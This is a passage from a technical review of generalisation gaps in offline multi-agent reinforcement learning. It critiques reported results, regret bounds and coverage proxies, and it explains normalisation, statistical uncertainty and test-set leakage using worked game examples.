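A method that uses rewards scores highest in all four environments, but the lead is only 0.006 on LBF and 0.01 on SMAX. The lead on Connector is many times larger than the standard errors. On RWARE, both reward-based methods beat behaviour cloning by at least 0.17, which is more than twice the standard error of the difference if the errors are independent.

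Neither Oryx nor CQL-Sable beats behaviour cloning in every environment. Oryx trails it by 0.15 on SMAX, and CQL-Sable trails by 0.235 on LBF and 0.107 on Connector. Comparing behaviour cloning with the better of the two in each environment also favours the reward-based methods. If all three methods were equally good, a reward-based method would still come first in all four environments about 20% of the time, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20.

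Oryx's combined lead over behaviour cloning, 0.752 against 0.718, is about the size of its standard error. The combined scores are also hard to interpret because neither a simple average of the four environments (0.743 for Oryx and 0.717 for behaviour cloning) nor an average weighted by number of test tasks (0.728 and 0.672) reproduces them. The weighted average also puts CQL-Sable slightly ahead of behaviour cloning, at 0.684, although the published column has it behind. The table supports an advantage for learning from rewards on RWARE and Connector, but not the abstract's claim that the approach "consistently outperforms" behaviour cloning.

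Hidaoui and colleagues attribute the contrast with 2024 to data quality. They write that the earlier study, by Mediratta and colleagues, relied on expert recordings, which suit imitation, whereas their own recordings are of mixed quality. This is not quite right, because the earlier study also tested mixed data, and behaviour cloning still came first overall. But that data came from only two stages of training, so a wider range of skill could still make a difference.

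The results across environments only partly fit this explanation. CQL-Sable does best relative to behaviour cloning on RWARE, which has the most varied recordings, and worst on LBF, where Sable learned quickly and most recordings show expert play. But the Connector recordings also show mostly expert play, and Oryx has its clearest win there.

Another experiment on RWARE compared recordings from the first two thirds of Sable's training with recordings from the final third. The early recordings gave the worst training and test scores for all three methods. The late ones improved training scores, especially for CQL-Sable, but barely changed test scores. If rewards helped on RWARE because the recordings included poor play, removing most of that play should have hurt the reward-based methods. Hidaoui and colleagues still recommend keeping a small share of poor episodes as negative examples, though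 they did not test this mixture separately.

Another possible explanation is that pessimism can lower value estimates differently in equivalent situations. Weltevrede and colleagues study a robot arm that trains with its shoulder at four evenly spaced points around a circle and is tested at other points. The best move is the same after any rotation. They prove that, under strict assumptions, value estimates can be far too low without harming generalisation, as long as they are too low in the same way after each rotation. Milder pessimism can generalise much worse if it breaks this symmetry. The recordings largely determine where the estimates are pessimistic, so uneven coverage of equivalent situations can break the symmetry.

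In a warehouse, swapping two identical robots should not change the value of the team's position. Randomising the order of the agents may help the network learn this. When Hidaoui and colleagues turned off both this shuffling and the masking of absent agents, test scores fell by about 16%. The drop is consistent with the symmetry argument, but it does not show how much each feature contributed. The theory also covers only a single agent, and nobody has checked whether it explains CQL-Sable's uneven results.

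### A cloning loss that helped on old tasks and hurt on new ones

In *MARL-GPT*, Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained one network on recordings from StarCraft battles, a football simulator and POGEMA, a set of grid maps on which robots navigate to goals. Each agent acts on its own observations, but all teammates run the same network. The loss has three terms, which train the network to estimate the values of actions, to favour recorded actions with above-average values, and to imitate all the recorded actions (cloning).

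They trained two versions on StarCraft battles of five units against five or six, one with the cloning part and one without. They also fine-tuned the network on a small set of recordings of battles with ten units on each side. Terran, Protoss and Zerg are the game's three armies, and the figures are win rates in per cent.

| Battle | Recorded for the first two versions? | With cloning | Without cloning | Fine-tuned |
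|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, 5 against 5 | Yes | 88 | 80 | 92 |
| Terran, 5 against 6 | Yes | 52 | 41 | 62 |
| Terran, 7 against 7 | No | 16 | 60 | 88 |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | No | 0 | 47 | 88 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | No | 0 | 8 | 81 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | No | 1 | 28 | 43 |

On these six battles, the gap between the mean win rates on recorded and unrecorded battles is 66 points with cloning and 25 without it. The version with cloning scores better in training but does far worse on the unrecorded battles. The fine-tuned network's results show that the larger battles are winnable, so their difficulty does not explain the zeros.

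When Nesterova and colleagues removed the cloning part, they also cut the weight on the part that favours better actions from 0.1 to about 0.03 to keep training stable, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of cloning. They do not report how much results varied between training runs for these battles either.

Their replays suggest why the network fails. A unit attacks by choosing an enemy's number, and the higher numbers never occur in small battles, so the network often fails to attack the last remaining enemies in a larger one. Imitation can only strengthen the habit of ignoring those numbers, because no recording contains them. Nesterova and colleagues trained a new network after adding recordings of one larger battle, the ten-unit Terran battle. Its win rate in the unrecorded ten-unit Protoss battle was 61%, compared with 0% for the version with cloning in the table.

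In POGEMA, cloning had the opposite effect. The recordings came from a planner that sees the whole map. On new warehouse maps, a network trained only by cloning reached 1.47 goals per time step, compared with 1.02 for one trained with the full loss. On new city maps, the two performed equally well. POGEMA rewards a robot for each step towards its goal but not for making way for another robot, so learning from this reward may discourage cooperation in narrow passages. Whether cloning harms performance on new tasks depends on the recordings and the reward.

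In another experiment, a decision transformer trained only on the Terran five-against-six battle won 38.8% of the time in that battle and 77.0% of the time in the held-out five-against-five battle. The gap is negative, at −38.2 points, because the held-out battle is easier.

### A bound on the regret in a new task

Hidaoui and colleagues support their results with a bound on regret. Write J_z(π) for the return of policy π in task z, and d for a measure of the distance between two tasks. For the trained policy π and any test task t, the bound is

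Regret(t) ≤ ε + 2L · (distance from t to the nearest training task)

The training error ε is the largest gap between π's return and the best return in any training task. The constant L limits how fast a policy's return can change as the task changes.

For the proof, let z be the nearest training task, r its distance from t, and π* the best policy for t. Then

1. J_t(π*) ≤ J_z(π*) + L·r, because moving from t to z changes the return of π* by at most L·r.
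2. J_z(π*) ≤ J_z(π) + ε, because π* cannot beat the best policy for z, and π is within ε of that policy.
3. J_z(π) ≤ J_t(π) + L·r, because moving back to t changes the return of π by at most L·r.

Putting the three lines together gives J_t(π*) − J_t(π) ≤ ε + 2L·r.

The proof makes three assumptions. First, every policy must be able to run in every task, which Hidaoui and colleagues achieve by filling the places of absent agents with zeros. Second, tasks must share the same distribution of starting states, or the distance must include the difference. Third, the training error must be bounded. On RWARE, the falling training scores suggest that ε grew as the researchers added tasks, so the test score can improve only if the other term shrinks by more or the bound was already loose.

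The third assumption, smoothness, is the most demanding. It requires every policy's return to change gradually with the distance between tasks. A policy that works well with eight robots may crash almost immediately with 32, and in this version of RWARE a single crash ends the episode. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness may fail when tasks differ abruptly in structure. Applying the bound to new partners would require a separate argument that smoothness holds.

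They suggest a distance based on the largest difference in rewards and transitions:

d(z, z′) = max over (s, a) of |R_z − R_z′| + (γ · R_max / (1 − γ)) · TV(P_z, P_z′)

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if two tasks lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and 1 if they never lead to the same next state. Suppose the rules of two maps differ only by one wall. An agent that tries to move through that spot is blocked in one map and moves on in the other, so TV is 1 for that action. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the maps are at least 99 · R_max apart.

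For this distance, the general formula from Hidaoui and colleagues gives L = 200. The bound on regret is then 2 × 200 × 99 · R_max = 39,600 · R_max, although no policy can earn more than 100 · R_max. A much smaller L may hold for real sets of tasks, but Hidaoui and colleagues do not estimate one. The bound is therefore a reason to expect nearby training tasks to help, but it does not predict any of the measured scores.

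### Coverage, and whether variety or nearness matters

Hidaoui and colleagues cannot compute the true distance, so they use a hand-made substitute called proxy coverage. They describe each task by two numbers, such as the number of allies and enemies in SMAX or the number of shelves and robots in RWARE, and rescale each number to between 0 and 1. Proxy coverage is 1 minus the distance from the test task to the nearest training task.

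The nearest training battle to the SMAX battle of 13 against 15 is 10 against 10. Across all SMAX tasks, allies range from 3 to 13 and enemies from 3 to 15, so the rescaled differences are 3/10 and 5/12. The distance is √(0.30² + 0.42²), or about 0.51, and the coverage is 0.49. The test battle of 9 against 10 is also nearest to 10 against 10, with a distance of 0.10 and a coverage of 0.90. Under this proxy, those two battles are almost the same, although the team is outnumbered only in the test battle.

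Hidaoui and colleagues note that coverage rises with the number of training tasks, as expected from the bound. But adding a training task can never increase a test task's distance to the nearest training task, so coverage would rise or stay level even if the policies learned nothing. Hidaoui and colleagues also divide each curve by its value with one training task, so its slope depends on which task comes first. Mean coverage of the seven SMAX tests is 0.83 with all five training battles, which would be a 3.5-fold rise if the first battle were 3 against 3, but only a 1.4-fold rise if it were 7 against 8. The ratios of multi-task to single-task test scores may depend on the first task in the same way.

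The bound also depends only on the nearest training task, so it ignores any rule that can be learned only from several tasks together, such as how to avoid traffic at any team size. Hidaoui and colleagues conclude that the diversity of tasks drives generalisation, but adding tasks can also bring the training set closer to the tests. The jump in the Protoss battle after Nesterova and colleagues added one ten-unit task suggests that closeness was the cause there.

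Connector could be used to test directly whether variety helps apart from nearness to the test tasks. If density means agents per cell, the largest training task, with 13 agents on a grid 39 cells wide, is the nearest one to all eleven test tasks, so by the proxy the other nine training tasks add no coverage. If only nearness mattered, a policy trained on recordings of that one task should do about as well on the tests as one trained on recordings of all ten, provided the training error was similar. A clear advantage for all ten would be evidence that variety itself helps. Hidaoui and colleagues do not report this comparison.

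## How to compute and read a gap from per-scenario returns

A raw gap mixes the difficulty of the scenarios with how well the policy plays them, as the negative gap in StarCraft showed. Separating the two also requires the best achievable return for each scenario.

### Splitting the gap into difficulty and regret

Write B(s) for the best return that any policy can achieve in scenario s. By the definition of regret,

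J(π, s) = B(s) − Regret(π, s)

Averaging both sides over the training scenarios, then over the test scenarios, and subtracting the second average from the first gives

Gap(π) = (mean B in training − mean B in test) + (mean regret in test − mean regret in training)

The first bracket depends only on the scenarios. The second is how much further the policy falls short of the best possible play when it has no recordings.

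In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the best possible return is 50 with the partner that always cooperates and 32 with tit-for-tat. The table splits the gaps of two policies, one that always defects and one, learned by behaviour cloning, that tosses a coin.

| Policy | Training return | Test return | Gap | Difference in best return | Difference in regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 36 | 50 − 32 = 18 | 18 − 0 = 18 |
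| Toss a coin | 40 | 24.25 | 15.75 | 50 − 32 = 18 | 7.75 − 10 = −2.25 |

Half of the defector's gap comes from having a partner that is harder to exploit, and half from its own failure to cooperate. The coin-tosser's gap comes entirely from the partner, since the coin-tosser is slightly closer to the best possible play with tit-for-tat than with the partner in its recordings.

The first bracket is the same for every policy scored on the same split, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts one policy's gap from another's. Here 36 − 15.75 = 20.25, which is also 18 − (−2.25). A researcher therefore needs the best returns to interpret a single gap, but not to compare two algorithms. Kirk and colleagues similarly say that when rewards are not comparable between training and test, the size of the gap may mean little but can still be used to compare algorithms.

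If a researcher draws the training and test scenarios at random from one pool, the first bracket is zero on average. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, treats this kind of sampling as a more restrictive form of generalisation. A split that isolates a social shift is not random, so the test partners may be systematically harder or easier than the training partners.

### Four scenarios, one failure

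Nobody knows the true best return in a game as complicated as Clean Up, so researchers use a specialist's return instead. In this invented example, a policy is trained on recordings from scenarios A and B but not C or D.

| Scenario | Policy's return | Specialist's return | Regret | Return ÷ specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.80 |
| B (training) | 60 | 80 | 20 | 0.75 |
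| C (test) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D (test) | 20 | 80 | 60 | 0.25 |

The mean return is 70 in training and 35 in test, so the raw gap is 35. The specialists' mean return falls from 90 to 65, which accounts for 25 points of the gap. Mean regret rises from 20 to 30, which accounts for the other 10. Dividing each return by the specialist's return on the same scenario gives means of 0.775 in training and 0.625 in test, so the normalised gap is 0.15.

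The policy matched the specialist in C and failed badly in D, which accounts for the whole test shortfall. Neither the raw nor the normalised figures show this difference. The policy appears to lose half its performance in unfamiliar scenarios on the raw figures, and to decline modestly on the normalised ones. The normalised gap would have been −0.225 if the benchmark had included only C, and 0.525 if it had included only D.

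The order of averaging also affects the gap. Dividing the total return by the specialists' total, rather than averaging the per-scenario ratios, gives 140/180 in training and 70/130 in test, for a gap of 0.24 instead of 0.15. This gives more weight to scenarios with high returns, such as D, whereas averaging the ratios counts every scenario equally.

Offline research can also use two kinds of specialist. Suppose the specialist in D that earns 80 learned online, and another that learned only from recordings of D earns 45. Of the policy's 60-point regret, 35 points then reflect the limits of learning D from those recordings. Only the other 25 concern generalisation, because they reflect the lack of recordings from D in the policy's training data.

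### What to divide by

Researchers have used several reference scores besides the specialist's. The next table applies four of them to the same policy, with invented reference returns.

| Reference | Reference return in A, B, C, D | Mean score in training | Mean score in test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100, 80, 50, 80 | 0.775 | 0.625 | 0.15 |
| Random floor, with the specialist as ceiling | 20, 20, 0, −100 (floor) | 0.708 | 0.833 | −0.125 |
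| Behaviour policy | 64, 48, 40, 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Best known agent | 100, 80, 50, 40 | 0.775 | 0.75 | 0.025 |

Using random play as the floor changes the score to (return − random) / (specialist − random). Random play is disastrous in D, so the policy scores 120/180, or 0.67, just by avoiding disaster, and the gap reverses. The same effect inflated the scores of Melting Pot's agents in Coins.

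Dividing by the behaviour policy's return shows how far the learned policy improves on recorded play. In this example the improvement is 25% in every scenario, but the recorded players in D were so poor that the learned policy is still far below the specialist there. If they had earned 10 in D instead of 16, and the learned policy's return had stayed the same, the gap would have been −0.375. The behaviour policy's return in a test scenario has to come from recordings kept out of training or from running the behaviour policy there.

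A gap measured against the best known agent can change even when the policy does not. If somebody builds an agent that earns 80 in D, the policy's gap rises from 0.025 to 0.15. Formanek and colleagues divided by the best published result in their 2024 audit. This suited their purpose of checking claims of progress, but would be a poor basis for measuring a gap over several years.

Specialists avoid these problems only if they perform well. If the specialist in D learned nothing useful and earned 20, the policy's failure there would count as a perfect score, and the gap would become −0.225. Exploiters in Melting Pot sometimes failed this way. Hidaoui and colleagues divide by online Sable's return, but they describe it once as the final return and once as the maximum.

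Best Response Proximity applies the same idea to zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without further training. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains an approximate best response to each test partner and divides the evaluated agent's return with that partner by the best response's return with the same partner. One minus this ratio is the regret as a share of the best response's return. The measure covers only test partners, so a generalisation gap needs the same calculation for the training partners.

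They divide by the best response's return because partners differ in skill. Suppose an agent earns 60 with an expert partner and 40 with a mediocre one, while the best responses earn 100 and 50. The agent's raw return is higher with the expert, but its proximity is higher with the mediocre partner, at 0.8 compared with 0.6. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used this measure in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and found that existing methods did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones.

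Ratios stop making sense when returns can be zero or negative. A policy that earns −20 where the specialist earns −10 would score 2 despite doing worse. Regret in raw points still works in such games, and readers can calculate both the ratio and the regret if a paper reports the return for every scenario.

### Why a small gap is not a merit by itself

A random policy can have a small gap simply because it performs poorly on both training and test scenarios. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) found that methods that generate their own practice levels also had small gaps despite poor test scores. They tended to do well on the levels they had generated, but their gaps were small because they did poorly on the original training levels. The paper proposes an additional "over-generalisation gap", which compares performance on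 the practice levels with performance on the original training levels. Offline researchers who add synthetic episodes to their recordings must also choose which episodes to count as training data when they compute the gap.

Kirk and colleagues suggest using the gap when choosing between algorithms with very similar test scores, or when strong assurance about test performance matters more to the user than the highest expected score.

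A policy can have a high return, no gap and no regret, and still behave in a way that few people would want. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, the training partner always cooperates, and the test partner retaliates only after ten defections, which is too late to affect the game. A policy that always defects earns the maximum of 50 with both partners. Each partner earns nothing, so each pair earns 50 in total, compared with 60 if both players had cooperated throughout. Dividing by a specialist's return would not reveal the problem, since a selfish specialist would also defect.

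The partners' mean return, one of Melting Pot's secondary measures, shows whether a policy harms its partners, and so does the collective return. Agapiou and colleagues did not use the collective return as their main score, partly because it is always zero in zero-sum games. Like the focal return, both measures need values for training and test. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether the policy harms its partners only when they are unfamiliar.

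### Seeds, episodes and scenarios

A score on held-out scenarios varies for at least three reasons: training the same algorithm again from a different random seed produces a different policy, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes, and a different choice of test scenarios would change the mean. Running more episodes reduces only the variation due to episodes, and training with more seeds does not reduce the variation due to the choice of scenarios.

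In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), the trained policy plays 10 episodes with each of 12 held-out partners, five from each starting position, for a total of 120 episodes on each layout of two cooperative games. In Coop Mining, a Melting Pot game, it plays with only three bots (a cooperator, a defector and a mixture of the two) but for 100 episodes with each, for a total of 300.

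To see which design says more about partners in general, suppose the mean return differs between partners with a standard deviation of 15, and that returns with any one partner vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20. For P partners and E episodes with each, the standard error of the overall mean is

SE = √(15²/P + 20²/(P · E))

The standard error is 4.7 with 12 partners and ten episodes each, but 8.7 with three partners and 100 episodes each, even though the second design has more than twice as many episodes. Treating all 300 episodes as independent would give about 1.4, which is six times too small. The 4.7 and 8.7 figures assume that the partners are a random sample, which is not quite true here. The three bots were chosen as distinct types, and the 12 partners were selected from 24 or 60 candidates.

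If the claim is only about those three bots, the variation between them is not sampling error, and 100 episodes with each is a thorough test. But "generalises" usually implies a claim about other partners too.

Pairing policies with each other also produces many scores from few independent policies. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains each method with ten seeds and pairs each policy with partners from other seeds. Ten policies can form 90 ordered pairs, but a single policy that coordinates unusually badly affects 18 of them, so the 90 scores carry less information than 90 independent ones.

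Published error bars often reflect only the variation between training seeds. In Hidaoui and colleagues' results, Oryx's mean score on the 11 Connector tests had a standard error of 0.002. If that reflected variation between tasks, the 11 scores would have a standard deviation of less than 0.01, which is hard to believe for grids of such different sizes. It more likely reflects variation between the three training runs, so it is little help in predicting how Oryx would do on eleven other grids.

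With few test scenarios, a valid confidence interval for the mean score is wide. The usual 95% interval multiplies the standard error by a factor from Student's t-distribution, which is 12.7 for two scenarios. For C and D, with scores of 1.00 and 0.25, the interval runs from about −4.1 to 5.4, which is too wide to be useful. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed scenarios, would give a narrower range of 0.25 to 1.00, but only because the resampled means cannot fall outside the two observed scores.

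If normalised scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.48 on each side of the mean with four test scenarios, 0.23 with nine and 0.10 with 36. *Molten Pot* has so few scenarios per substrate that it is much better suited to identifying particular failures in a substrate than to estimating the average gap.

Comparing two algorithms in the same scenarios is easier, because subtracting one score from the other in each scenario removes much of the variation in difficulty. Still, an algorithm must win six scenarios out of six to pass the conventional 5% threshold in a two-sided sign test, since winning all five of five gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

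Summary scores that resist outliers can hide the failures that matter most. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores. If a policy scores 0.9 with six partners and 0.1 with two, its interquartile mean is 0.9, but its ordinary mean is 0.7. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also recommend showing 95% confidence intervals and the spread of scores across partners. With only a handful of scenarios, a table of all the scores takes no more space than these summaries.

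### Training on the test side and testing on the training side

A researcher who has recordings from both sets of scenarios can run the experiment in both directions, training on each set and testing on the other. Training on the original test scenarios also produces specialists for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, an accurate learner that has varied recordings of tit-for-tat and can observe the round number will cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last.

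| Recordings from games with | Return with "always cooperate" | Return with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| "Always cooperate" | a = 50 | b = 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | c = 32 | d = 32 |

The gaps in the two directions split as follows:

a − b = (a − d) + (d − b), or 36 = 18 + 18

d − c = (d − a) + (a − c), or 0 = −18 + 18

In each line, the first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the scenarios, measured by a policy's return in each one when its training data includes recordings from that scenario. The second bracket is the return lost when those recordings are left out. Averaging the two gaps cancels the difference in difficulty and leaves (18 + 18)/2 = 18.

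The gap of zero in the second direction is misleading by itself. The policy learned with the more demanding partner and then failed to take advantage of an easier one, so the two effects cancelled. It missed 18 points that it could have earned for itself, as many as the defector missed with tit-for-tat. A reader who cares about the pair's total might still prefer this policy, since the partner that always cooperates earns 27 with it and nothing with the defector.

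The average gap can hide a difference between the two directions of transfer. In the invented Clean Up example, the team trained with a threshold of two earned 40 at that threshold and 20 at a threshold of three, while a team trained with a threshold of three would earn 35 at both. The gaps are 20 and 0, which average 10. But lacking recordings from the test scenario lowers the return by 15 points when the threshold rises and by only 5 when it falls. Publishing all four returns preserves this detail.

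One set of recordings may also be better than the other. The effect cancels out of the average gap if the poorer recordings lower c and d by the same amount, but not if they mainly harm performance in familiar scenarios. The two datasets should therefore still be as similar in size and range of skill as possible.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* names role changes and reciprocity thresholds as shifts for Molten Pot. A researcher can reverse either shift by swapping the training and held-out scenarios. With nine scenarios, a researcher could also hold out each one in turn. Every scenario would then be used for both training and held-out evaluation, and differences in difficulty would cancel if all scenarios had equal weight. This takes nine training runs per seed, and the nine results are not independent because the training sets overlap heavily.

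### Leakage through checkpoints and settings

Test scenarios can influence which policy is chosen even if none of their episodes are in the training data. Training usually produces several saved copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and a researcher has to choose one. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, but their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 6 points above the mean, so choosing by test score shrinks the gap by about 6 points without improving generalisation. Choosing by training score inflates that score instead, which widens the gap.

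Formanek and colleagues published both final and maximum returns in 2024, which show how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. This choice works the same way on held-out tasks as on the familiar ones they tested. On the Medium recordings of five marines against six, independent Q-learners led behaviour cloning by 4.86 points at the end of training, but by only 3.43 points when maximum scores were compared. On poor recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, one value-learning method reached a mean return of 967 during training but finished at −1,464. A researcher who reported only the maximum would have missed this collapse, which a user without a simulator could not have avoided.

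Their protocol allows evaluations during training for plotting curves, but not for influencing the run. The main result is the final return, and the average and maximum are extra information. They kept each algorithm's settings the same across all scenarios of an environment to limit the "online tuning budget", their term for the amount of live play a researcher uses to choose settings.

Agapiou and colleagues tuned their agents on a limited set of substrates, using the collective return in training and the return of exploiter agents rather than the generalisation score. But exploiters train directly on test scenarios, so a little information about the test bots may still have reached the settings. Hidaoui and colleagues' choice of checkpoint may have leaked test information more directly.

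The standard remedy is a third set of scenarios for validation, as in Procgen, where new levels can be generated as needed. Splitting nine social scenarios into five for training, two for validation and two for testing leaves very few in the last two sets. Validation by live play also requires a simulator.

### Choosing a policy from the recordings alone

A researcher with no simulator could hold back some recorded episodes and check how well each policy predicts the actions in them. This rewards imitation, so it would penalise a policy for improving on the recorded play. Importance weighting estimates a new policy's return by giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy is likely to take. With several agents, the weights become extreme, and they multiply over the steps of an episode. If seven players chose at random among five actions each, a policy that always picks one particular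 combination would match one recorded step in 78,125 on average, and that step would get a weight of 78,125.

Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, address a related problem in small single-move games. They fit several models of the players' payoffs to recorded play, each allowing a different number of players' actions to interact, and then have to choose one. The chosen model must predict what would happen if the players acted differently, but the usual method picks the model with the lowest error on held-back recordings, which show only how they did act.

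Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1, and in the recordings each independently picks 1 with probability p. A model leaves out a payoff of c that arises only when both pick 1. This omission causes a mean squared error of c²p² in recorded play. If one player switches to always picking 1, the error becomes c²p, which is 1/p times as large. At p = 0.1, the error after the switch is ten times the error measured on held-back recordings.

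The method fits the models on half of the recordings and finds a solution for each. A solution is a joint plan from which, according to the model, no player would gain by committing to one fixed action instead. It then uses the other half to estimate each model's error, with confidence intervals, under every proposed plan and every one-player deviation from those plans. The method picks the simplest model whose worst plausible error is close to the lowest. It abstains if the intervals are too wide, or if a plan or deviation involves actions that could not occur in the recorded play.

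Abstaining is necessary because some questions have no answer in the data. Wang, Cao and Tang construct two games in which player 1 never picks action 1 in the recordings. The recordings look identical, but switching to action 1 would earn that player 0.50 on average in one game and 0.55 in the other. No rule based on the recordings can tell the games apart better than chance.

The method was tested on 2,048 synthetic games under various conditions, and intervals were computed over games rather than runs because runs of the same game share its payoffs. In a version where every available model was too simple, the method reduced the players' mean incentive to deviate by 0.014 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.015) compared with ordinary selection, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The result was better in 49% of games, the same in 25% and worse in 26%, so the method did worse in many games even though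 the interval around its mean improvement was narrow. Simpler versions without confidence intervals had a larger mean improvement, 0.017, which suggests that scoring the models in the right situations mattered more than the caution those intervals added.

These games have two actions per player and known recording probabilities, so they are much simpler than a game in which seven players clean a river over many steps. The method also applies only to new actions in a game that the recordings cover. A partner whose rule never appears in the data is like the case of p = 0, where the correct response is to abstain.

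A researcher can still choose a policy without using the test scenarios by setting aside all the recordings of one training scenario, training on the rest and estimating each candidate policy's return from the recordings set aside. Those recordings must be varied enough to show how that scenario's partners respond to each candidate. The method tends to pick the best policy for the final test only if partners change in a similar way between the remaining training scenarios and the one set aside as they do between the training and test scenarios.

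## What a gap says about deployment with unseen partners or in unseen environments

A deployed policy will encounter partners and environments that the benchmark's designers did not choose, but a held-out gap can still inform the decision to deploy it. The gap can show that a claim of robustness is false, and it can be used to rank methods under a stated change of partner or map. If the split isolates one change, the gap can also help identify the kind of partner that causes the policy to fail.

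Refuting a claim is the most reliable of these uses. Suppose a developer claims that a Clean Up team can cope with any partner that starts cleaning once two, three or four others do. A single test partner that waits for three others disproves the claim if the team fails with it and a specialist succeeds. This holds however the researcher chose that partner and however common such partners are.

Passing a test with a few held-out partners proves little about how a policy will perform in deployment. Suppose four test partners are drawn at random from those the policy will meet. A policy that fails with 53% of deployment partners would still succeed with all four about 5% of the time, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. With nine test partners, a policy that fails with 28% would pass about as often. Benchmark bots are not a random sample of future partners, so even these weak guarantees do not apply to tests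 that use them.

### Three partners that leave the same recordings

Suppose instead that every recorded focal agent in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma cooperated in every round. One dataset comes from games with a partner that always cooperates, and another from games with tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat had no defection to copy, so it also cooperated throughout, and both datasets contain only ten-round games of mutual cooperation with a return of 30.

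An algorithm that receives identical data for both partners cannot tell them apart, but the best policy is to defect in every round with the first partner and only in the last round with tit-for-tat.

A third partner also fits these recordings. It plays grim trigger, cooperating until the focal agent defects once and then defecting for the rest of the game.

| Policy | Return with "always cooperate" | Return with tit-for-tat | Return with grim trigger |
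|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Defect, cooperate, then act on the partner's second move | 48 | 31 | 6 |

The policy in the last row tests its partner with one defection. It was the best choice for an equal mix of the first two partners, but it relies on a partner that retaliates to forgive it later. With grim trigger, it earns 5 in the first round and a total of 1 in the other nine. A designer who knows which partners are likely can build a suitable test into a policy, but must get that knowledge from outside these recordings.

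Behaviour cloning would always cooperate here, and so would a method sufficiently pessimistic about unrecorded actions. Such a policy earns 30 with all three partners, so its gap is zero whichever partners are held out. That zero holds only for play without defections. If the deployed policy defects by mistake in the first round and then cooperates, it earns 32 with the partner that always cooperates, 29 with tit-for-tat and 5 with grim trigger.

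### Recordings of an equilibrium are not enough

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves a similar result for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The proof uses two single-move games. The row player wants the number in the chosen cell to be high, and the column player wants it to be low.

| | Column player picks b₁ | Column player picks b₂ |
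|---|---|---|
| Row player picks a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row player picks a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The recordings cover every cell except the one at the bottom left, so they look the same for both games. The equilibrium is a₁ and b₁ in game 1 and a₂ and b₂ in game 2, and the recordings include both of these cells. The missing cell holds the payoff one player would get by deviating from the equilibrium, and without it no algorithm can tell which game the recordings came from. The best an algorithm can do is have both players choose each action half of the time. In either game, the two players' possible gains from switching then add up to 0.25.

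Cui and Du conclude that the recordings must cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by one player. A single agent needs much less coverage. With one fixed partner, a pessimistic learner can find a good policy if the recordings cover the situations that such a policy leads to. The recordings of mutual cooperation don't meet even this weaker requirement when the partner always cooperates, because they contain no defections.

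*Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) extends the argument to games with several moves in sequence. It shows that recordings of the equilibrium strategy are again insufficient, and that even covering every one-sided deviation does not guarantee that the paper's algorithm converges to an equilibrium. However, *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) points out that Cui and Du's requirement is a worst case. In favourable games, the recordings need to cover only the deviation that looks best under optimistic estimates.

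These results explain why Nguyen and Wellman consider it generally infeasible to verify an equilibrium from offline data. Their experiments use a bargaining game in which two players with private valuations take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items. They recorded 500, 1,000 or 2,000 games, played either at random or by a mixture of five equilibrium policies.

With 2,000 games of equilibrium play, Nguyen and Wellman's method reached a mean regret of 0.88, while an earlier method that blends its solution with behaviour cloning reached 1.92. They explain that a mixture of several equilibria need not be an equilibrium, so imitating strong players can produce a weak strategy. To measure these regrets, they had to train best responses online in the real game, which a developer who has only recordings cannot do before deployment.

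Measuring a generalisation gap with fixed partners does not require an equilibrium. Equilibrium matters when the partners' developers can respond, for example by retraining their agents to exploit the newly deployed one. Low regret with the current partners then does not guarantee low regret after those partners change.

### The coverage bound after a change of partner

Hidaoui and colleagues bound the regret in a new task by that task's distance from the nearest training task. The bound also applies to partners if each partner counts as a task and the state includes the history of play. However, the distance they suggest takes the largest difference over all states and actions, including those that neither policy in question would reach.

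Just after a defection, tit-for-tat is certain to defect and the partner that always cooperates is certain to cooperate, so the total variation distance is 1. With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 5, the two partners are at least 0.99 × 5 / 0.01 = 495 apart, although nobody can earn more than 50 in the ten-round game. A policy that never defects earns 30 with both partners, so the bound still holds but is too loose to be informative about this policy.

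The hand-made substitute for the distance has the opposite fault of missing differences that affect return. It describes tasks by features such as the number of robots or shelves. Clean Up scenarios 4 and 6 differ only in the background player's threshold, so such a measure would put them at distance zero. Yet in the invented example with those scenarios, this difference halved the return of a team that always sent two cleaners.

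A tighter bound would compare only the returns of the policies that matter. Let z be a training partner and t a test partner, and write Δ(π) for the absolute difference between J_t(π) and J_z(π). The same three steps as in the original proof give

Regret(t) ≤ ε + Δ(π) + Δ(π*)

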